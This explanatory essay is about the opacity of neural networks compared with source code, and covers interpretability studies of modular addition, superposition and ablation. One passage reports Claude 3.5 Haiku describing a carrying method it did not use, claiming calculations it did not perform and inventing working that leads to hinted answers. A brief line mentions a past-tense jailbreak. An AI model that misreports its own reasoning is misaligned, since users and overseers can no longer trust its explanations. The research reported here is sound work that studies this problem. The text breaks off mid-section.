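# Why Learned AI Models Are Harder to Understand Than Hand-Written Software, and What This Means for Controlling Them

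## What does it mean to understand a program or a neural network?

Hand-written software consists of instructions that people chose and wrote in a programming language. Today's leading AI systems are instead built around a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of them (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers can inspect every weight but still cannot, in general, explain why a model gave a particular answer. This is usually called opacity, the lack of a human-understandable account of why a system produces its outputs, even when all its parts are visible.

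Opacity matters because people want AI systems to be aligned and controllable. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A controllable system is one that people can reliably direct, correct and stop. Definitions vary, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), for instance, defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. A system can also have one property without the other. For example, a car is controllable but doesn't pursue anything.

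### A loan rule and a neuron

Suppose a bank wants to refuse applicants whose debts are too large for their income. A programmer might write this:

```
def approve_loan(income, debt):
    limit = 0.4 * income   # policy: debt must stay under 40% of income
    return debt < limit
```

This is source code, the human-readable text of a program. The first line gives the rule a name and lists the two facts it needs. The second works out the largest acceptable debt, and the third returns "yes" if the applicant's debt is below it. The words after the # sign are a comment, which the computer ignores. If a customer with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000 wants to know why the bank refused her, an employee can point to the second line, which set her limit at 12,000. If the bank changes its policy, the programmer changes the 0.4 in that line.

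A single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, can do the same job. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. (Real neurons usually add a constant and pass the total through a simple curve as well; the example leaves both out.) Let the inputs be income and debt in tens of thousands, and let a positive total mean "approve". Training begins from more or less arbitrary weights, say 0.5 for income and −0.3 for debt. The bank's records include a customer with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 who never repaid, so the right answer for her is "refuse". The neuron computes

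0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.9

which is positive, and therefore wrong. The training procedure now lowers each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. With a step of 0.1, the income weight falls by 0.3 to 0.2, and the debt weight falls by 0.2 to −0.5. For the same customer the total is now

0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4

and the answer is "refuse". A little algebra shows what the adjusted neuron does in general: its total is positive exactly when debt is under 40% of income. It makes the same decisions as the three lines of source code. (The starting numbers are rigged so that one correction is enough.) But nobody at the bank decided on 40%. The figure fell out of one customer's record, the starting weights and the size of the step. Nor does 0.4 appear anywhere in the neuron, which holds only 0.2 and −0.5, and the pair 2 and −5 would give identical decisions.

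A large network connects many neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a formula that measures how wrong the output is. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for all the weights at once, which direction of change would reduce the loss. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text, over an immense number of examples. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer that developers want. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network produces while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

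### Production, prediction and mechanism

Understanding a system can mean knowing how people produced it, being able to predict what it will do, or knowing the mechanism behind what it does. People gain all three kinds of understanding of the loan rule together, so they rarely need to distinguish them, but they can understand a trained network in one of these ways and not the others.

Developers know very well how they produce a network. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn what each line does. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, beginners often have to write their own version of backpropagation. Developers of commercial models also know what data they used,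 even if they seldom publish it.

Designers lack an explanation of why training produced these weights and no others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this gap learning opacity and stresses that it affects even designers with full access to the process. Anyone can trace the bank neuron's 40% to a single customer, but nobody can give that kind of account when billions of examples have each adjusted billions of weights.

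The companies that build the largest models say they do not directly design how those models work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares the work to growing a plant. His company chooses the network's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the inner mechanisms emerge from these. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the company's staff design the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that result. Both companies were promoting their own research into the problem, but a firm has little commercial reason to exaggerate its ignorance of its own product.

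Developers can partly predict a network's behavior by holding back some examples from training and measuring how often the network gets them wrong. If real use resembles those examples, this error rate is a good forecast of the error rate in use. That may be enough for some purposes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes computational reliabilism, the philosophical position that researchers may justifiably believe an algorithm's results if the process yields trustworthy ones most of the time.

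But an error rate cannot be used to predict which inputs a model will get wrong, and it becomes a less reliable forecast once the model is used in ways that differ from the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several examples. Researchers got past a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, developers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models also sometimes gain abilities during training that are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. By contrast, someone who reads the loan rule can work out its answer for every possible applicant in advance.

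Knowing the mechanism means knowing the intermediate steps and which parts of the system carry them out. OpenAI's researchers learned this for one very small skill in a network they trained on Python code, which is closing a piece of quoted text with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later step looks back to the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This small circuit still did the task when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

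That explanation is about as complete as such explanations get, and the conditions were favourable. The model was far smaller than a commercial one, and the researchers had forced most of its weights to zero to make it readable. Even so, large parts of its computation remained unexplained. Researchers understand ordinary large networks much less well. Developers have explained fragments of large models, but no large model as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that they could not say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's quotation-mark result, still opens with the statement that researchers understand "very little" about how neural networks work.

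*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing which algorithm a system follows and knowing how its code or weights carry out that algorithm. Understanding a mechanism requires both, which helps explain why trained networks are harder to understand than hand-written programs. A programmer normally starts with the algorithm and then writes code for it. A researcher studying a trained network has the weights but no known algorithm to compare them with, because training produced both at once.

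### What source code offers a reader

The three lines of the loan rule contain much information that the numbers 0.2 and −0.5 do not. Most obviously, the names "income", "debt" and "limit" show what each number stands for. In a real bank's software, the rule would also be one of hundreds of separate functions, each with a stated job, such as checking identities or calculating interest. Someone investigating a refused loan could ignore nearly all of them.

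The program also has a comment and, in a well-run project, a specification behind it that states what the program is supposed to do, separately from how it does it. A specification lets a reader call the code wrong. If the figure in the bank's policy document is 35%, then the 0.4 in the code is a mistake, even if the program runs smoothly. The closest thing a network has to a specification is its loss, which is a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues note that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers want. For example, predicting the next word well only partly overlaps with helping a customer well.

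Finally, a programmer writes source code for reasons, and other people can ask about them. If someone asks why the limit is 40%, she may answer that a regulator requires it. Training produced the weight of −0.5, and no one had a reason for choosing that value. All of this gives a reader of source code somewhere to start, though the code may still be wrong, and serious faults can stay hidden in it for years.

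### Weights as a compiled program

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a compiler usually translates it into a binary, a long string of simple instructions for the processor. The compiler discards the comments and usually the names. The loan rule becomes something like "fetch the number at this place in memory, multiply it by 0.4, and compare it with the number at that other place." Someone who has only the binary has complete access to the program and can run it, halt it and look at any part of its memory, but she still has to work out that it concerns loans. Engineers call this work reverse engineering.

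Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) argues that researchers who study neural networks are in a similar position. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped start mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a network computes, and how, from its weights and activations.

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
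| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable, at some place in memory | Neuron, or a pattern across several neurons |

The last row matters most. Olah observes that a statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. The same is true of weights. We can understand the −0.5 in the bank's neuron only because we know that it multiplies a debt. Deep inside a large network, a weight of −0.5 connects one unlabelled neuron to another, and to interpret it a researcher must first find out what both neurons stand for. That depends in turn on how other weights connect them to the rest of the network. A researcher can therefore have a full list of the weights without knowing what quantities they operate on.

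Olah argues that studying behaviour alone is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A black-and-white image of only 28 by 28 pixels can take 2<sup>784</sup> forms, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. A program's instructions are finite but describe its behaviour on every possible input, and so do a network's weights, if someone can learn to read them.

A neural network is harder to reverse-engineer than a compiled binary in one respect. The binary was compiled from source code, so an engineer can be fairly confident that tidy variables exist, and most bytes of memory hold one thing at a time. A network never had source code, and although some of its neurons correspond to a recognisable property, such as the presence of a car in a picture, many respond to several unrelated things. This is partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than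 it has neurons.

Olah is hopeful anyway, because operating systems are also enormous and people often manage to understand their binaries eventually. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful. They think that meaningful understanding requires a compact description, and that some tasks may not have one. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for the board game Go. Much of what a network must store about the world also consists of specific facts that can't be derived from any principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no more readable.

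The demand for compactness seems too strong. Engineers understand an operating system without holding a compact description of it in their heads. They study one part at a time and look up what they need. A long list of facts about balloons would be no obstacle either if they could find and read each fact. Understanding a network therefore depends less on its size than on whether it can be divided into parts that a person can interpret separately, and nobody has yet shown this for most of any large network. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for networks that is good enough for a programmer to write a powerful one directly, without training. This is already easy for the bank's neuron, since anyone who wants a 40% rule can write down 0.2 and −0.5.

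## How does a trained network do a sum that a programmer writes in one line?

The bank's neuron was easy to read because it held only two weights and matched a rule that people already knew. To find out what a network comes up with when it has more room, researchers often use modular addition: add two numbers, divide by a fixed number p, and keep only the remainder. A clock does this with p = 12, which is why three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. A programmer needs one line for it:

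```
return (a + b) % p   # % gives the remainder after division
```

If p is 5, a is 3 and b is 4, the sum is 7 and the line returns 2.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this task with p = 113. The network had one layer, 512 neurons and just over 200,000 weights. The researchers fed it a and b as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and by the end it answered nearly all of the others correctly.

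The researchers found nothing like + or % in the weights. According to their analysis, the network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. The method is easiest to follow with p = 5. Five numbers spaced evenly around a circle are 72° apart, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are simply the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates:

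3 → (−0.81, −0.59)

4 → (0.31, −0.95)

It then needs the point at the sum of the two angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With the numbers filled in, the new cosine is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the new sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is the position of the number 2. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because 216° + 288° = 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°.

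Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest for the number closest to this point. The score is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where k is 1 in this example. The network can calculate it by multiplying the coordinates it already has by fixed weights and adding the results. For 3 + 4 the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

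The network picks the highest score, so the answer is 2.

The number k, which the researchers call a frequency, sets how far around the circle each step goes. With k = 2, each step covers 144° instead of 72°, and the order around the circle becomes 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the five scores for each answer. In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough, since the right answer always scores 1 and the others score less. But 113 numbers sit close together on a circle, and at frequency 14 an answer that is wrong by eight still scores 0.998, so a tiny disturbance could put it ahead of the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total for the two frequencies is about 0.01, while the right answer's is 2. An answer that is wrong by sixteen scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies,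 but its score at frequency 52 is negative.

### Testing the account and what it cost

Wavy patterns can be fitted to many things, so the researchers measured how well the waves fit. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A formula with only the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the scores over all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

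The stronger evidence came from altering the network's computation. When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they replaced the output of the 433 neurons with the values their formulas predicted, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. If the network had been doing the sum some other way, the last two changes should have broken it.

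Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also used the rotation method. Each used only three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. The same explanation therefore applied to them too, but researchers had to work out the frequencies again for each network.

Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that parts of it apply only to small networks on this one task. It also required the right mathematics, as later work on multiplication illustrates. Transformers can learn to multiply two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Researchers who looked for waves in these networks found every frequency present at once, so the method seemed different from the one used for addition and harder to read. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of tool. Its analysis reorders the numbers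 according to which power of some base number leaves each one as a remainder. For p = 5, the powers of 2 from 2<sup>0</sup> to 2<sup>3</sup> leave the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 4 counts as 2<sup>2</sup> and 3 as 2<sup>3</sup>. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds the exponents and gets 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, which leaves the same remainder as 12, namely 2. With the numbers in this order, the analysis found only a few clear frequencies and showed that the network was multiplying by adding exponents.

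Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they had shown what the layer of neurons produces but not how. Each neuron can only add up its weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero, so it is not obvious how a few hundred such operations yield the cosine of a sum.

### When the method changes and the answers do not

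During training, the network's answers revealed little about its method. After about 1,400 passes through the training examples, it had memorised them, getting them all right but doing badly on the held-back pairs. Its results on both sets stayed roughly the same for about 8,000 more passes. Then its accuracy on the held-back pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

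Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been changing throughout the long flat stretch. At various points in training, they removed the five frequencies from the scores and looked at the effect on the training examples. Early on, this did little harm because the network was relying on memorised answers. Later it did more and more harm, which meant the network was now getting the same answers by rotation. The visible jump came only afterwards, when training cleared away the memorised answers. It did so because it included a steady pressure towards smaller weights, and the rotation method needs less weight than a table of answers. Someone who watched only the outputs would have missed the network switching methods.

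The change mattered, however, because a memorised table gives the same answers as a rotation on the 30% of pairs used in training but is useless for the other 70%. Developers could test all 12,769 possible inputs to this network without understanding its method. They can't test every input to a language model, and its method determines what it will do in the cases nobody has tried.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Its networks had so many wrong answers in their training data that they got only 0.40% of sums right. Yet their input weights formed regular waves whose positions were related in the way that addition requires. Idealised networks that kept those positions but replaced the messy learned weights with clean waves got 95.8% right, though some of that accuracy came from the idealisation. Still, low accuracy seems to be no more reliable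 a guide to what a network contains than high accuracy.

### Is there one method or several?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and called Nanda's rotation method the Clock. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. It normally works out these proportions afresh for each input, which lets the network multiply two varying numbers together, as the Clock requires for products such as cos x cos y. Zhong and colleagues then fixed the proportions so that a and b always counted equally. The altered network still reached 100% accuracy, but apparently by another method, which they called the Pizza.

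The Pizza method starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. In the example with p = 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77). All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one straight line through the centre of the circle. For the answer 2, the line passes through the midpoint of 0 and 2, the midpoint of 3 and 4, and the position of 1 itself (for 1 + 1). The network therefore only has to find which line a midpoint lies on, like someone finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires adding numbers and ignoring minus signs, which ordinary neurons can do.

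The two methods leave different traces in the scores. If a and b are far apart on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the Pizza's scores shrink, by the factor

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

This is 0.81 for 3 + 4 but 0.31 for 0 + 2, although both have the answer 2. The Clock gives both pairs the same scores. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the altered network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

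The Pizza method fails on a single circle when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot tell them apart, even though their sums differ. With only one circle left in place, the network got 32.8% of sums right. The full network got 100% right by combining several circles on which different pairs are opposite.

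Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks in which attention was partly fixed. As they let more of it vary, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to use both methods at once. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was even lower for deeper ones. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

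This was discouraging for anyone who hoped that an explanation of one network would apply to others. Two papers from 2025 give more reason for optimism. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Each clue leaves many candidates, but only 10 fits both. In a network, each frequency supplies a vaguer clue, because its neurons respond when the answer lies in a certain neighbourhood of their circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin between the right answer and the others grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found about that many in networks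 of many sizes and designs. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

Later that year, several of the same researchers wrote *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They trained hundreds of new networks and downloaded two that Zhong's team had published, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, rather than one by one. In both downloaded networks, over 99% of the variation in the group's input lay in the flat disc that midpoints form, so the network labelled Clock was also a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

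If they are right, the middle of Nanda's account needs revising too, because it assigns part of the multiplication to attention. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the final scoring would remain. The dispute is also partly about what counts as the same method. Small changes to a and b affected the scores differently in Zhong's two networks, and a reader who cares about such differences may want two names for them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives another description, in which a majority vote among frequencies decides the answer. This fits the idea of combining imperfect clues well, but it concerns simpler two-layer networks.

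Simple one-layer networks use every available frequency, about p/2 of them, while networks that have more layers, or that can adjust how they represent their inputs, use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues can produce this change at will but list its cause among the things nobody has explained. They note that mathematicians have understood the task itself for about 1,500 years.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

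The networks described so far did only modular arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024, learned to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of how it processes particular prompts. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One success was the sum 36 + 59, which the model answers correctly without writing out any steps.

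Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model works along parallel paths, rather than recalling a memorised answer or using the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, while another determines its last digit exactly. According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the second path includes a feature that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. This is more like an entry in a table than a calculation. The model then combines the results. If the rough estimate puts the answer in the nineties, for instance, only 95 ends in 5.

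The last digit of a sum is its remainder after division by 10, so this path solves the same kind of problem as Nanda's network. The programmer's one line or the carrying method would also solve both problems. All of these methods give 95 as the sum or 5 as its last digit, so nobody could tell from the answer which one had produced it.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. This doesn't match what they had found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic because texts rarely show how to produce a sum in one go. If so, the explanation is predicted text, just like the answer, and nothing in training forced it to match the computation that produced the answer. The mismatch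 can therefore be explained without supposing that the model intended to deceive.

A comment in source code can be wrong in the same way, for example if a programmer changes the line it describes and forgets to update the comment. But a reader can check the comment against the code, whereas users of Claude see only its explanation of how it did the sum, not the computation itself.

Some of the model's accounts are accurate. Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the model wrote out its working. The researchers found features for the intermediate step that this working implied, taking the square root of 64. Given a cosine that was too hard to calculate, the model sometimes claimed to have calculated it anyway, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding, since their tools capture only a fraction of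 what the model computes. When they added a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted value. Invented working can look as convincing as real working, so the researchers had to examine the model's internal computations to tell them apart, which took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

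## Why are a network's weights so hard to read?

Researchers had to work hard to read the addition networks, even though everyone already understood addition. Part of the difficulty comes from how training finds weights, part from how networks store information, and part from their size. Learning alone does not explain the difficulty, because some learned models, including some neural networks, are easy to read.

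### Training rewards only the answers

The loss measures how good a network's outputs are, so if two sets of weights give equally good outputs, nothing in ordinary training favours the one that a person could follow more easily.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Researchers can draw the output of any single neuron in the same way. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the software varied the networks behind those pictures to make the next generation. The other network had the same layers but started with random weights, and the researchers trained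 it in the usual way to copy the finished skull.

The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but they do so differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture match only at the output, after twelve layers of patchy patterns, and changing any one weight only distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has pasted slightly different copies of the same logic throughout a program.

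Nobody chose the bred network's weights either, yet they are orderly, so automatic search does not have to produce disordered ones. But the evidence covers only a few simple pictures, and generations of visitors may have favoured networks that vary in orderly ways. Ordinary training could reproduce the skull only after the researchers rearranged the bred network into regular layers. They offer their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

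### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one feature, but this is impossible because the network represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a tiny network five numbers, each the strength of one feature between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze them into two numbers and then restore the original five:

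h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b)

Here x is the list of five strengths and h is the pair of numbers in the middle. The weights W give each feature an arrow in a plane, and h is the sum of the active features' arrows, each scaled by that feature's strength. To recover a feature's strength, the network calculates how far h extends along that feature's arrow and adds a constant b. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero.

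When all five features were usually active, the network learned to represent the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, with arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart.

Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only feature A is active, at strength 1. The reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and A's:

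| Feature | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from A | 0° | 72° | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| Reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After subtracting 0.31 and removing negatives | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and E seem slightly present although they are absent. A threshold of 0.31 removes this interference, and the ReLU removes the negative readings. The threshold also lowers A's reading to 0.69, but making the arrows about 1.2 times as long and raising the threshold to 0.45 would bring it back to 1.

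The scheme fails when some combinations of features are active together. If A and C are both at strength 1, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow pointing along B. The reading for B is then 0.62, while A and C get only 0.19 each. After the threshold of 0.31, the output shows a weak B and neither A nor C. But if each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only about 8% of inputs. The network can therefore represent five features instead of two, with occasional errors.

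The pentagon also explains why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Suppose the two numbers in h are the outputs of two neurons, one horizontal and one vertical. Suppose also that arrow A points to the right and stands for French text, while B stands for street addresses and E for dates. The horizontal neuron then gives 1 for French text and 0.31 for an address or a date. A researcher looking for a single concept that links these inputs would not find one. Rotating the pentagon would not help, because five arrows cannot lie along two axes. Every weight that leads out of the horizontal neuron also passes on a mixture of all five features, so it has no single meaning either. The arrows are the meaningful units, but a list of weights does not mark their directions.

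Larger networks have far more room for superposition. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Language also seems to suit superposition, since most features of text, such as references to Martin Luther King, are rare.

Even so, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. The neat shapes they found depend on artificial data in which features occur independently. In real text, features often occur together, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the arrangement of features for the months of the year follows how they occur together. Mixed neurons may also have causes other than lack of room. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came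 to respond to several features by accident during training, although the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. If that is common, building wider networks will not be enough to produce neurons that each respond to one feature.

### What happens when researchers remove a part

If a programmer deletes the line that sets the limit in the loan rule, the program stops with an error, and the line's purpose becomes obvious. Researchers also delete components of networks and watch what changes, but the results are harder to interpret because large networks spread a task over many components that affect one another.

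*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model as the model recalled facts, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so can encourage it to develop backups.

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to step in as backups were already active, partly cancelling the effect of the one that researchers removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 points to the right answer and another, which responds to the first, takes away 3, for a total of 7. If a researcher silences the first neuron, the second stops responding and its −3 disappears too. The total falls from 7 to 0, so the first neuron appears to have added 7 points, although it added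 10.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights that judged whether statements were true. They turned a signal down in steps and then reversed it, rather than only deleting it. A backup should switch on at some point, whereas a counterweight should change steadily. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 pushed against the signal and 16 reinforced it.

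The task was narrow, and the researchers selected components whose output related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other tasks or components. They also found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of each model's judgement, so the work is not always spread evenly. Under either explanation, though, the effect of deleting a part is an unreliable measure of what it did.

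### Several explanations for one network

The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza showed that experts can examine the same weights and describe different methods. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the tests that interpretability researchers normally use. They chose a task called XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write it in either of these ways, among others:

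(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

A network's weights can fit many explanations of how it computes its answer, whereas source code would show which method the programmer had used. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which has only four possible inputs. The network had two middle layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to test nearly every possible explanation. They found 85 parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then tried to assign a logical operation, such as "and", to each neuron in these parts. On average, 536 different assignments fitted each part, giving over 45,000 explanations in total.

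They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate formulas and searching for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when the researchers altered those steps. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

When the researchers widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

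There are so many explanations partly because the tests are lenient. A part that can compute XOR by itself may not be the part that the whole network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also account for the components left out. They also accept that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them change it. That is reasonable for XOR, where all the explanations agree on every possible input, but less so for a language model, because nobody can test it on every input.

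### Narrow rules and sheer size

Ordinary arithmetic in language models may not have a short explanation like the one for modular addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, the largest with 70 billion weights, answer questions such as 226 − 68. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the answers in that range, so it cannot pick out 158 by itself. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and 158 gets the highest score because enough of these small increases add up. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

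In the model they studied most closely, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to answer correctly, or about 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that, according to earlier studies, deleting such neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities largely intact. Researchers can therefore find the rules and read most of them one at a time, but they don't have a summary much shorter than the full list. The same is true of stored facts, such as those about balloons.

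Kumar and colleagues suspect that models often contain several versions of a rule where one would do. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals in all three. This suggests that it did not add both lists the same way. Six trials on an old model are weak evidence, and such errors become rarer as models grow. However, the two skulls show that correct outputs do not rule out duplicated machinery.

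Size makes all of this worse. A person looking at one weight a second, without sleeping, could get through Nanda and colleagues' addition network in under three days, but a billion weights would take 32 years. Researchers use computers to do this, but a larger network also has more overlapping features to separate, more components that may affect the one under study, and, if XOR is any guide, more rival explanations to rule out.

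### Learning, form or size?

A neural network that nobody trained can help show what learning contributes. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can carry out. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind then wrote Tracr (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

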